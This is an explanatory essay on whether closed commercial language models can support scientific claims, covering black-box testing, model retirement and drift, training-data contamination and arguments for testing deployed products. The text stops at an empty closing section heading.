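# Should closed commercial AI models be tested? The case from irreproducibility and the case from practical use

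## What a closed model is and how the dispute arose

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. It repeats this calculation word by word to produce an answer, an essay or a piece of software. The best-known models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are commercial products. Their makers keep them on company computers and sell access through websites and programming interfaces. Scientists use the same channels to give the models medical exams, programming tasks and psychology experiments, and publish the scores.

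Some researchers think people should stop testing closed models. Nobody outside the company can look inside such a model, hold it fixed or count on running the same test next year, and these researchers see little scientific worth in results that nobody can check. Others reply that people already rely on these systems, so it matters what they can do and where they fail, and outsiders can learn a fair amount about both by testing. The disagreement affects a lot of published work. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* that commercial closed models made up 77.7% of 8,931 model mentions across 5,242 biomedical papers.

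### From prompt to answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a commercial model answers graduate-level science questions. The researcher types each question (the prompt) into the company's website, or writes a small program that sends the questions through the API, an interface that lets software send prompts to a hosted model and receive answers. The researcher then marks the answers against an answer key and reports the percentage correct. This is black-box testing, which means judging a system only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs.

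Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. They list many things the procedure may contain. The provider usually places its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and few providers publish any part of them. Filters may screen the prompt, and web search, a knowledge base or the user's earlier conversations may add material. One or more language models then run, and they may produce hidden reasoning before the visible answer.

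The model then produces probabilities for the next word. Separate software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The software could always pick the most probable word, but Michaelov and colleagues say this is rare today. The usual methods involve some chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers within a few hours. Providers generally do not say which method they use. Finally, another filter may block or alter the output.

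So the researcher's percentage describes the deployed system, which is the whole product a user interacts with, including the model, its hidden instructions, filters, search and other tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international agenda for safety research, similarly defines an AI system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters.

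When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added automatic checks that screened prompts for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Through the API, flagged prompts were refused unless the tester had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reported how much this changed one score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI recorded 93.18% with the fallback on, which ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

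Neither number measures Fable 5 alone. The 93.18% is for a product that contains two models, and the 55.56% depends heavily on how often the filter fired. A tester who wanted to separate the two models' answers in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to check the logs, because the tool recorded the switch there but not in the answer text.

Anthropic's apps now label each such response with the model that wrote it, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. But the checks still run on every request, they cover files and search results as well as the user's own words, and Anthropic updated the biology check in August 2026. A biology test run on Fable 5 in July and the same test run in September therefore went through different filters under one model name. Researchers call a change over time in the answers given under the same name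 "drift", and a filter update can cause it without any change to the model itself.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the company's website or API, without access to its weights or training data. Above all, the company withholds the weights. They are the numbers that training adjusts, and they define how the model behaves, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains in its case for releasing them in stages.

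Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's R1. Michaelov and colleagues apply the term only if the release also includes the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model handles), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word. A researcher who has all this can run the model without hidden instructions or filters and inspect its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Access to both weights and activations is called white-box access.

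The other advantage of released weights is that the company cannot recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) usually raises this as a worry, because nobody can take back a dangerous model, but it also means that a laboratory with its own copy can test the same model next year. The drawback is that most of the strongest models are not released this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the most capable models in its evaluations have consistently been closed.

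The developer of a fully open model publishes its training data and training code as well as its weights. This matters most when a score looks suspiciously good. If the test questions or their answers were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may be repeating text it was trained on. Researchers can check for this by searching the data for the questions, but if they have only the weights, they have to guess from the model's outputs, however many times they run it.

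### Reproduction and replication

Critics of closed models usually object that nobody can repeat the studies, but "repeat" can mean two things. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, distinguishes them in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A different team reproduces a result by obtaining it with the original team's experimental setup and materials, and replicates it by obtaining it with a different setup and independently developed materials. ACM used the two words the other way round until May 2020, when it swapped them to match the other sciences, so older computing papers may use them with the opposite meanings.

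The dispute over closed models is about reproduction. Researchers can share their prompts, code and marking scheme, but not the model, because they never had it. Once the provider retires the model, so that nobody outside can run it, other teams cannot reproduce the work. They can still replicate it by putting the same question to a different model, but that is a weaker check. If a newer model gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explained in March 2023 in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*.

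ACM asks for the same measurement "with stated precision" over multiple trials, not the same words in every answer, so a model can meet this standard even if its choice of words is partly random. If a model scores 80%, 79% and 81% on three runs, another team can check the score of about 80%, as long as the model is still available and has not changed.

That proviso is hard to meet with a commercial model. Providers offer snapshots, dated versions that they say they will not change, and OpenAI tells customers that its snapshots are stable. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, note that how far this promise holds in practice has yet to be shown. When they set out to rerun other people's studies of OpenAI models, they found that their work fitted neither ACM definition. The setup was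 not quite the same, because the models might have changed since the original experiments, but it was not independent either, because they were using the original materials. They therefore used the two terms interchangeably.

### The withdrawal of Codex

The problem became concrete for many researchers in March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, a model it had built on GPT-3 and trained to write software. Codex had been available since 2021 as a free, limited beta, and it was the basis of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. OpenAI announced by email on Monday 20 March that support would end that Thursday. In the email, which a customer posted in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company named four models and encouraged everyone to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

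To estimate how many papers relied on Codex, Kapoor and Narayanan searched for computer-science preprints written after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract, and found 96. That count could be too high, because a paper can mention Codex in its abstract without relying on it. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it was too low, because it leaves out papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft.

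Twitter user jkronand (2023) was among those caught partway through a project, a tutorial on prompting methods and how they combined to give high scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The notebook ran on code-davinci-002, one of the four models. The user said that all the papers in the field over the previous year or so had used it too. That is probably too sweeping, but the model did have users well outside programming. Most of the arguments in the later debate already appeared in the replies. One person replied that academics should have been using open-source tools from the start. Another accepted the concern about the scholarly record but warned against investing too much in the behaviour of particular models when the state of the art keeps moving.

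According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), OpenAI's defence was that Codex had been a free beta with heavy limits from the beginning and should not be confused with the company's widely available models. This is partly fair, since researchers had built on a model with no promise that it would last. But if they had been able to download Codex, they could have kept using it after OpenAI discontinued it.

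OpenAI then partly reversed its decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had not realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified and offered access for "a limited period of time". Microsoft, which also hosted code-davinci-002, closed it to new deployments in July 2023 and, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, set July 2024 as the end for existing ones. Some people could therefore use the model for more than a year after the Thursday deadline, but anyone who simply wanted to check a paper could not.

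Three days' notice would be unusual now. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, although it may retire previews with about two weeks' notice and may move faster for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026 after exactly six months' notice. That gives a business time to switch, but is less help to a researcher whose paper may be in peer review for much of a model's life.

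Withdrawal is not always the company's choice. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, with immediate effect. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

The argument that followed the Codex episode was as much about GPT-4 as about Codex. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March without publishing its weights or training data. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies software for human language, were under pressure to compare their systems with it. By 3 April the programmer Simon Willison (2023) had linked to a post in which the language researcher Anna Rogers argued that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". Three years later, Michaelov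 and colleagues were still working out which scientific claims a closed model can support.

### Ivanova's two settings

Anna Ivanova of Georgia Tech presents both sides in a guide to testing the cognitive abilities of language models, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2025. According to Georgia Tech (2025), the article gives 14 methodological considerations for designing such studies and interpreting their results. Ivanova agrees with critics that some checks are impossible on closed models, such as searching the training data for the test questions, and that this is an argument for not running the studies at all. However, Ivanova argues that the tests can still show which tasks people can rely on the models for, what AI can in principle do, and what risks it carries.

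These benefits require different kinds of evidence. To know whether a model is reliable at a task, one needs a success rate for the product as people use it, which a black-box test can supply for the version tested. One good result may be enough to show what AI can do in principle. Such a result is an existence proof, which shows that a behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs. Assessing risk requires both kinds of evidence. A single harmful output shows that the danger is real, but deciding how much to worry requires knowing how often such outputs occur.

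Ivanova proposes dividing studies by purpose. Basic science should prefer open models, while applied studies may use both open and closed ones. For example, a linguist who asks whether a program can learn grammar purely from reading text needs to know what text it read and whether the language model produced the sentences without help from another component, and a closed model hides both. But a hospital that wants to know whether an AI product drops drug doses when it summarises patient notes should test the product with its filters and hidden instructions in place, because that is how the hospital will use it. The hospital can measure the error rate without knowing the cause.

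The word "prefer" leaves room for exceptions, since a basic scientist with a question about the most capable systems may find no open model good enough to answer it. The two settings also overlap, because the same experiment can be used to make both kinds of claim. Suppose a team gives GPT-4 a few hundred diagnostic cases. The team can report, as an applied finding, that GPT-4 as OpenAI sold it that spring diagnosed most of them correctly. To claim that language models can reason about disease, the team would need evidence it does not have about training data and components, because that claim is about how a whole class of programs works. Ivanova's division is therefore probably more useful for classifying the individual claims in a paper's conclusion than for classifying whole papers.

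Applied evaluations also go out of date. A hospital that reads a careful evaluation of GPT-5 in January 2027 will no longer find the model on OpenAI's standard API, so it will have to decide how far the result applies to whichever model has replaced it.

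## The argument that closed models cannot support scientific claims

Researchers who propose a new method in natural language processing usually have to show that it beats a baseline, an existing system used for comparison. For some years the standard baseline was BERT, a language model that Google had released for anyone to download. By spring 2023 GPT-4 was taking over that role. Rogers responded with *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023), which she wrote mainly for junior researchers, with help from nine colleagues. She proposed a rule that reviewers and conference chairs should not require a comparison with any model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible".

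She counts a model as "open" only if people can download it, run it offline and pass it on to others even if the original provider withdraws it, and if the developer documents the training data for each version. An open-weight model with undocumented training data is therefore closed by her standard, though not by that of Michaelov and colleagues. "Reasonably reproducible" means that the developer has published enough code, data and detail for somebody else to train the model again. Her example was BLOOM, a multilingual model that outsiders could in theory rebuild, although they would need a supercomputer.

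### What goes wrong in each kind of paper

Rogers worked through the kinds of paper that people in her field usually write, with GPT-4 as the running example.

Many papers claim that a new method improves on the best existing one. Suppose a team changes how a model handles long documents, and its model then beats GPT-4 by three points on a summarising test. The team wants to credit the change, but OpenAI has not explained how GPT-4 works, so GPT-4 may already use the same technique. Even if it does not, the gap could come from the size of the model, the training data, the training settings or a lucky random starting point. The test may also have been in GPT-4's training data. With an open baseline, the team could train two versions that differ only in the new technique and compare them. Rogers concluded that developers can learn from GPT-4's score only how well some unknown combination of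 current methods and data can do. That gives them a target, but not evidence that their own idea works.

This argument seems right for papers about methods. It is less convincing when a paper claims that its translation system is the best one a user can get, because that claim is false if a commercial product translates better, regardless of how the product works.

Other papers propose a benchmark, a set of test questions with an agreed scoring method that many teams use to track progress. Good benchmarks are expensive to make, and their creators hope they will stay useful for at least a few months. If someone submits the questions to a company that trains on its users' input, the company's next model may score well because it was trained on them. Researchers can opt out of having their own data used, but that does not protect a public benchmark, since one careless colleague can leak it.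 Rogers also complained that OpenAI treated this contamination inconsistently. Its GPT-4 report left out BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, because it was contaminated, but included results for writing exams listed as 100% contaminated.

Other papers show that a model can or cannot do something. Rogers's example was the report that ChatGPT could play chess, badly. It is much less surprising that a program that predicts words can play chess if its training data contained many chess games. Without access to that data, researchers cannot tell whether they have found a property of language models or only what was in one company's text collection. Reporting a failure helps the company fix those particular cases, which makes the next model harder to examine.

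The chess objection is stronger than the worry about fixes because, if it holds, the researcher's conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The worry about fixes concerns what a company will do with a conclusion that may be correct.

Rogers raised a similar worry about papers on bias, expecting companies to patch the specific outputs that researchers reported. But she made an exception for this work, calling independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary", and suggested ways to do it. Researchers could study whether people check a chatbot's answers, whether students learn more with one, and whether a product works equally well for different groups. They could also document past harm and trace it to the model. None of this requires knowing what the model was trained on. So although Rogers wrote that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied", her post allows for many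 kinds of research on the products and their effects.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has since adopted a softer version of her rule. Its guidelines list the demand for a comparison with a closed model among common problems in reviews, and authors can report reviewers who make it. ACL Rolling Review cites contamination and the general lack of information about closed models as reasons. It also rejects the assumption that scientific questions are worth asking only about the best models. Reviewers may still ask for the comparison if it "directly bears on the claim" in the paper, which covers the translation example, and authors remain free to use closed models.

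### Three problems with drawing conclusions

Michaelov and colleagues give a more general account of what goes wrong than Rogers, who organised her case around the habits of one field. They consider any study whose conclusions are meant to hold beyond the runs it reports, from a prediction that a model will do about as well next time to broad claims about how language models work. They identify three obstacles, which they call the versioning problem, the credit assignment problem and the information restriction problem.

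A model's past answers are informative only if the same name still refers to the same system. GPT-4o, for example, came in three dated versions from May, August and November 2024, and the default could change with each release. A paper that says only "we used GPT-4o" could refer to any of the three. Some chat products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two people testing the same model on the same day may not be testing the same thing. Researchers have measured large changes between versions of one model, and providers eventually retire the old ones.

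A provider could do a lot about this. Michaelov and colleagues say it would have to let users choose an exact version, keep it available long enough for most comparisons, and give credible assurance that it has done both. They know of no provider that does all three. Dated snapshots already let users choose a version, so the main gaps are long-term access and assurance.

The credit assignment problem is that outsiders cannot tell which part of a closed system produced a result. In 2023, Schick and colleagues gave a language model access to a calculator, and the combined system did better at arithmetic than the language model alone. This is unsurprising when everyone knows about the calculator, but if a company had added one without telling anyone, testers might have concluded that the language model had learned arithmetic.

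Outsiders cannot strip away a product's other components to test the language model alone, although a company could offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate and compare complete commercial products if the versioning problem were solved, but the researchers still could not explain why one product did better than another. The credit assignment problem therefore affects claims about the language model inside a product much more than claims about the product as a whole.

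The information restriction problem is that a closed system usually returns only text, while many tests need the probabilities behind the text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's sentences are physically plausible, and gives it a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" would be an unusual but possible ending, while "water" would not work. With an open-weight model, the researcher can check whether "leaves" has a higher probability than "water". A closed model might just answer "clothes", which doesn't show how probable the other two words were.

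The researcher could ask the closed model which of the two words makes more sense, but this is a different test because it depends on the ability to answer questions about sentences. Earlier work suggests that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models do better at this, so the change could favor commercial models. (Fine-tuning is further training after the main training run, often to make a model better at following instructions.) A similar problem arises in medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is. The model can write "90% sure", but this may not match the probability it assigned to the diagnosis.

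Some APIs return probabilities for the words the model produced, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that returns them for words the researcher chooses.

### Does model X reason better than model Y?

An invented example shows how these problems weaken an ordinary claim. In May, a team gives two closed models, X and Y, the same 500 logic puzzles. X solves 84% and Y solves 78%. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time, so the team writes that X reasons better than Y.

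Suppose a team tests two closed models in May and finds that X outperforms Y. In November, after both companies have updated their models, a second team repeats the test and finds no difference. The second team cannot tell whether the first made a mistake or Y has caught up, and if the May versions are no longer available, it has no way to find out. The first team should at least have limited its claim to "X and Y as of May".

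Even in May, the team does not know how much of the gap between the two products comes from their language models. X's product might pass logic puzzles to a separate program that solves them, or spend ten times as long as Y's on hidden reasoning. Y might have lost points because a filter blocked some harmless puzzles. The Fable 5 scores showed that this can happen.

"Reasons better" is also a claim about how the models reach their answers, but the team has seen only the answers. Y may have assigned the correct solution almost as high a probability as the wrong one on every puzzle it missed, and X may have relied on superficial patterns in the wording. If the team had the weights, it could compare the probabilities of the possible solutions and check whether irrelevant changes to a puzzle shift them. It can still reword the puzzles and count the errors using only the text output, but that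 test is cruder.

The team can still say that in May the product sold as X solved more of these 500 puzzles than the product sold as Y. This result could help someone choosing between them that month, but it is much weaker than a finding about reasoning.

Michaelov and colleagues sort research goals by how much each one suffers from these problems:

| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
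|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task (an existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Generate possible solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only with a remedy for versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only with remedies for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only with remedies for all three problems | Yes |
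| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, though it may also take training data or code |

Closed models are good enough for the goals in the top two rows because those goals don't depend on running the model again. For example, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt discovered and proved an inequality in algebraic geometry in 2025 in collaboration with AI. Other mathematicians can check the proof line by line, and it will remain valid even if the company shuts the model down.

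The middle rows are more debatable. Versioning problems can be partly remedied, and Michaelov and colleagues ask only for access over a "reasonable period". A snapshot that stays available for two years would give other teams a fair chance to rerun a study, even though nobody outside the provider could prove that it was unchanged. Their phrase for these rows, "only in principle", seems too harsh for a modest claim about a long-lived snapshot, but about right for a claim about whichever version is currently offered under a model's name.

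### Contamination

X may also lead because its developer trained it on the puzzles. Such contamination is a fourth reason to distrust results from closed models, but *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks* (2025) points out that it applies to any model whose developer keeps the training data secret. Many open-weight models are in this group. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, when overlap between the training data and the test could affect the results.

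Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches large open collections of training text for benchmark questions and publishes a contamination rate for each benchmark. Companies probably train closed models on much of the same web text, so a high rate should also make people suspicious of closed models' scores on that benchmark. But the rate cannot show what a particular company included in its training data or removed from it.

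To check whether a closed model was trained on a benchmark, researchers can ask it to produce examples from that benchmark, or give it the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) explain in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* why a negative result is weak evidence that the model has not seen the questions. Some providers block outputs that closely match the training data, so the model may have memorised a question without being able to repeat it. Training on a question can also raise a score without the model memorising its exact wording.

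Researchers may give a company their test questions simply by running a test, which is a less obvious route into the training data than the company collecting them from the web. Balloccu and colleagues set out to measure how often this had happened with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during their first year of public use. They found 255 papers that appeared between late November 2022 and early October 2023, and kept 212 after excluding those with no real evaluation. They then checked how each team had accessed the models. Under OpenAI's policy, the company might train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but would not train on data sent through the API, so they counted only use of the website as a leak.

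By this measure, 90 of the 212 papers, about 42%, had leaked data. Together they exposed more than 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. Some teams had included the correct answers, either as worked examples in the prompt or because they were asking ChatGPT to mark other systems' work.

The total is an estimate of exposure. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had sent the whole dataset unless their paper mentioned taking a sample, which may make the total too high. They also counted only the largest leak when several papers used the same dataset, so the total may be too low. They could not tell whether OpenAI had trained on any of the material. They cite earlier work that found ChatGPT improved, after updates, on tests people had already given it. That fits their concern, but general improvement in the model would produce the same pattern.

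Their count is now mostly of historical interest, because researchers' use of the website fell quickly after OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API in March 2023, and anyone who runs thousands of test questions today would normally use an API. A test can also leak without its answers, which remains a concern. Each prompt contains a question and instructions for the task, and Balloccu and colleagues cite evidence that further training on such text can improve a model's performance even without the correct answers.

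### Private tests and fresh questions

One response is to keep the test secret, which researchers can do with an open-weight model by running the model on their own machines. A closed model runs on the company's machines, so the company receives all the questions on the first run, and researchers then have to rely on its promise not to use them.

Companies may well keep this promise, because breaking it would risk their business customers and their reputation among researchers. But outsiders cannot verify that they do, and policies differ between products and change over time. Rogers noted that OpenAI's promise about API data dated only from 1 March 2023, so it did not cover anything researchers had sent to GPT-3 before then. Even a well-meaning company would find it hard to remove test questions afterwards. Balloccu and colleagues point out that testers add instructions around the questions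 and sometimes reword them, so a search for the original text would miss many copies.

Test makers can instead write new questions. A model whose training ended in April cannot have been trained on a puzzle written in June. Some benchmarks add recent material automatically, while others generate new problems from templates or reword old ones. Rewording is the weakest method because a model that has learned the original may recognise a close variant.

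Fresh questions deal with contamination fairly well, but only for a while. Once somebody sends them to a provider, the provider could train on them, and if the test makers publish the answers, a system with web search can look them up. Replacing the questions frequently can also make the versioning problem worse, because scores become harder to compare over time. If a model scores 70% on the spring questions and its successor scores 75% on the autumn questions, the autumn set may just have been easier. Testers would normally check by running the old model on the new questions, but they cannot do that if the provider has retired it.

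Researchers also can't use new questions to find out what else is in the product or the probabilities behind its answers. In the example of X and Y, a new set of puzzles would rule out memorised solutions, but the team would still not know whether X's lead came from its language model or from something added to it.

### How far the critics go

The strongest form of the argument is that closed models are not proper objects of scientific study. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, whom Rogers quotes, wrote that ChatGPT could be "3 raccoons in a trenchcoat" as far as outsiders could tell, and that they therefore had no way to study such systems scientifically. Rogers applies this view to research into what language models are and how they work, but not to research on how commercial products affect people.

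In psychology and the social sciences, the argument is often about using models as instruments. A psychologist might have a model sort 10,000 diary entries by emotion, with no interest in the model itself. Crockett (2026), a psychologist at Princeton, argues in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* that researchers cannot build a reproducible social science on models whose construction is opaque, whose outputs are unstable and whose owners have other goals, and that they should insist on open-source models. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling similarly warns that companies might change their training data or business models at any time.

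These problems do not all matter equally when a model is used as an instrument. The psychologist does not need to know which component sorted the diaries, and can check the results by having people label a few hundred entries. Versioning is a bigger problem, because once the provider retires the model, nobody can apply the same measurement to new diaries. The psychologist can still publish the original labels for others to check.

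McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), including Crockett, make a more moderate case in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*. They say that language models are rapidly changing how psychologists do research and that proprietary models put transparency and reproducibility at risk. They want researchers to prioritise open models and to standardise how they report their use of any model. Prioritising open models still allows researchers to use a closed one when they have a good reason.

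For a single issue, at least one journal has set a much stricter rule than ACL Rolling Review's, which protects authors from having to use closed models but does not stop them from doing so. Psychological Science's *Special Issue Call for Submissions*, with a deadline of 15 March 2027, requires authors to make their entire pipeline reproducible and explicitly rules out "black box commercial offerings" where a language model is part of the technical workflow. The call also invites work on how people interact with language models, so the exclusion seems to be aimed at closed models as research tools.

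Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers should use an open-weight model if they can, and otherwise explain how the closed model might undermine their conclusions and what they did about it. They think reviewers would be entitled to reject a paper that failed to do this. They don't accept the argument that closed models are cheaper and easier to use, because saving money on an experiment doesn't help if nobody can rely on its conclusions. They also think a high reported score is generally not reason enough to choose a closed model, since the score has the same weaknesses as any other result from a closed model. But they accept closed models in studies of how people use AI products, and in studies of harmful outputs, where a single example may be enough to matter.

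Other proposals are less demanding. ACL's publication ethics policy encourages, but does not require, researchers who need language models to use open and ethically sourced ones. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) provides an agreed list of what researchers should disclose. Crockett and McLoughlin also co-wrote that checklist. They can consistently want their colleagues to switch to open models and want those who have not yet switched to report exactly what they used.

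## The argument that testing closed models still informs decisions

The critics mostly address researchers who can choose which model to study. The case for testing closed models starts from decisions about particular products. For example, a hospital that is about to buy software for summarising patient notes needs to know whether that software leaves out drug doses. If the software runs on a closed model, the hospital can't learn this from a study of an open one, however careful the study is.

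The two sides can agree on what the companies hide and still disagree about whether to test closed models, because they are trying to infer different things. A scientist wants to know why language models behave as they do, and hopes the answer will also hold for models that nobody has built yet. A hospital, school or regulator wants to know whether one product is good enough for one job. The problems that Michaelov and colleagues identified don't affect the scientific and practical inferences equally.

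### What a buyer needs to know

Suppose the note-summarising product contains a hidden drug database that corrects doses. The database would mislead a scientist studying the model, just as a hidden calculator would in a test of arithmetic, but the hospital is buying the database along with the rest of the product. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a mathematical treatment of what tests can establish, lets the tester choose whether to test the bare model or the deployed system with its prompt template, tools and method of picking words. The conclusion needs to be about whichever one was tested.

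The credit assignment problem returns if the hospital wants to fix an error. If the product drops doses in 2% of notes, the hospital cannot tell whether the language model leaves them out or a filter removes the names of controlled drugs, so it has to guess whether rewording the instructions would help.

The lack of probabilities also matters less to the hospital, because its doctors will read only the text. A summary without the dose is wrong however confident the model was, so the hospital can still count errors. But it loses a useful safety measure, since good confidence estimates would let it send doubtful summaries to a pharmacist.

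Contamination makes a published benchmark score as unreliable for a buyer as for a scientist, because a model that has memorised an exam may do much worse on new patients. The hospital can largely avoid this problem by testing the model on its own notes, which were never on the web.

The versioning problem, however, fully affects the hospital, because the product it tested in March may not be the one its doctors use in June.

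### Watching machines from the outside

Before ChatGPT was released, *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a field that would study AI systems much as ethologists study animals, by observing them and experimenting on them in their surroundings. Its examples included software that scores loan applicants, ranks news and sets online prices. Companies keep much of this software secret, and in many settings outsiders can observe only its inputs and outputs. Rahwan and colleagues added that even the source code may be a poor guide to what a system will do, especially once it interacts with people and other programs. In a Nautilus essay, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, Rahwan and Cebrian compared certifying an AI as ethical from its code to certifying a person as good from a brain scan.

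Two basic study designs work on a closed system. Researchers can put one machine through different conditions, or put several machines through the same condition, for example by placing identical adverts on several platforms and comparing what each platform does with them.

But *Machine behaviour* only partly supports the defenders of closed-model testing. It borrows the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution. Outside tests are best suited to function, meaning what the behaviour does for the people and institutions around it. Questions about mechanism and development, such as whether the training data or the algorithm produced a behaviour, usually require access that companies withhold. Rahwan and colleagues wanted researchers to combine both kinds of knowledge.

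AI systems also differ from animals in two ways that support the critics. First, scientists can take apart and alter an AI system more easily than most living things, but a company that keeps its model closed prevents them from doing so. Second, designers can change a machine after releasing it, while animals in the wild don't all change within a few months. Rahwan and colleagues gave the example of a software update that alters millions of driverless cars at once.

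Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make a similar case for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of answering one question. They argue that a final score reveals little about how an agent reached its result, and that testers should watch its actions and vary its surroundings. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the study of behaviour complementary to work on models' internals. These are good reasons to test behaviour, but they apply equally to open models, so a researcher still needs a reason to test a closed model instead of an open one.

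### What a single success shows

One reason to test a closed model is that it has done something no open model has done. A single clear success is enough to show that the task can be done, whichever component of the system produced it.

However, a success is good evidence of ability only if it would be hard to get by luck. One correct answer to a four-option question is weak evidence, since guessing works a quarter of the time. Selecting answers can also mislead. If a researcher collects 1,000 answers and publishes only the best one, it shows what the model can do when an expert chooses among its attempts, which may be much more than it can do for a user who reads only the first.

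It can also be hard to tell what ability the success demonstrates. Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test made of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the model has to say what is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. The test's designers thought this would require knowledge about the world, and by 2020 language models scored over 90%.

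Other researchers then found that simple word associations were enough to answer more than a tenth of the original items. For example, in a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, the association between "racecar" and "fast" is enough to work out what "it" refers to. Another team deleted parts of the sentences so that the remaining words should have given no reason to prefer either answer, but the models still did better than chance. The models had passed the test, but passing was weaker evidence of world knowledge than it had seemed.

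Practical users also need to know whether a model relies on cues in the test questions, because their own cases may not contain those cues. A tester can check for this in a closed model by shortening the questions and seeing whether it still picks the right answers. Ivanova also recommends using many tests that differ in content and format. A model that does well on 20 varied reasoning tasks is less likely to have relied on shortcuts in all of them.

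### Upper baselines and answers people can check

A closed model's success can also help researchers interpret other models' failures. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) had language models play word games, such as describing a word without using certain forbidden words. The overall score combined how often a model finished a game within the rules with how well it played. None of the four openly available models reached 5 out of 100. GPT-4, a closed model, scored about 59 with the same prompts, so the games were playable and the open models were weak at them. Without GPT-4's score, the open models' results could also have meant that the games were unplayable or the instructions unclear.

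GPT-4 served here as an upper baseline, a high score against which to measure how much other systems could improve. Chalamalasetti and colleagues called the use of paid closed models in academic research "less than ideal" and hoped that open models would soon catch up. Their comparison also slightly favored OpenAI's models, because they had checked that GPT-3.5 could follow the prompts and had not adjusted them for any other model. That could explain a difference of a few points, but probably not a gap of more than 50.

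Michaelov and colleagues allow closed models as upper baselines, "however unstable", and compare this to the long-standing use of Google Translate as a target for translation research. Such a baseline doesn't show why one system outperforms another, so Rogers's objection still holds for a paper that credits a three-point lead to a new technique.

Answers that people can check, such as Schmitt's proof, are a stronger case, because people can rely on the check instead of trusting the model. The same is largely true of a program with good tests. But this works only where checking is much easier than doing the job. To check a summary of a patient's notes, a doctor has to read the notes, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

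A checked proof is mainly a contribution to mathematics. It shows that the model can produce such a proof, but a mathematician deciding whether to ask the model about the next problem also needs to know how many of its other proofs were wrong.

### Products in use and evidence of harm

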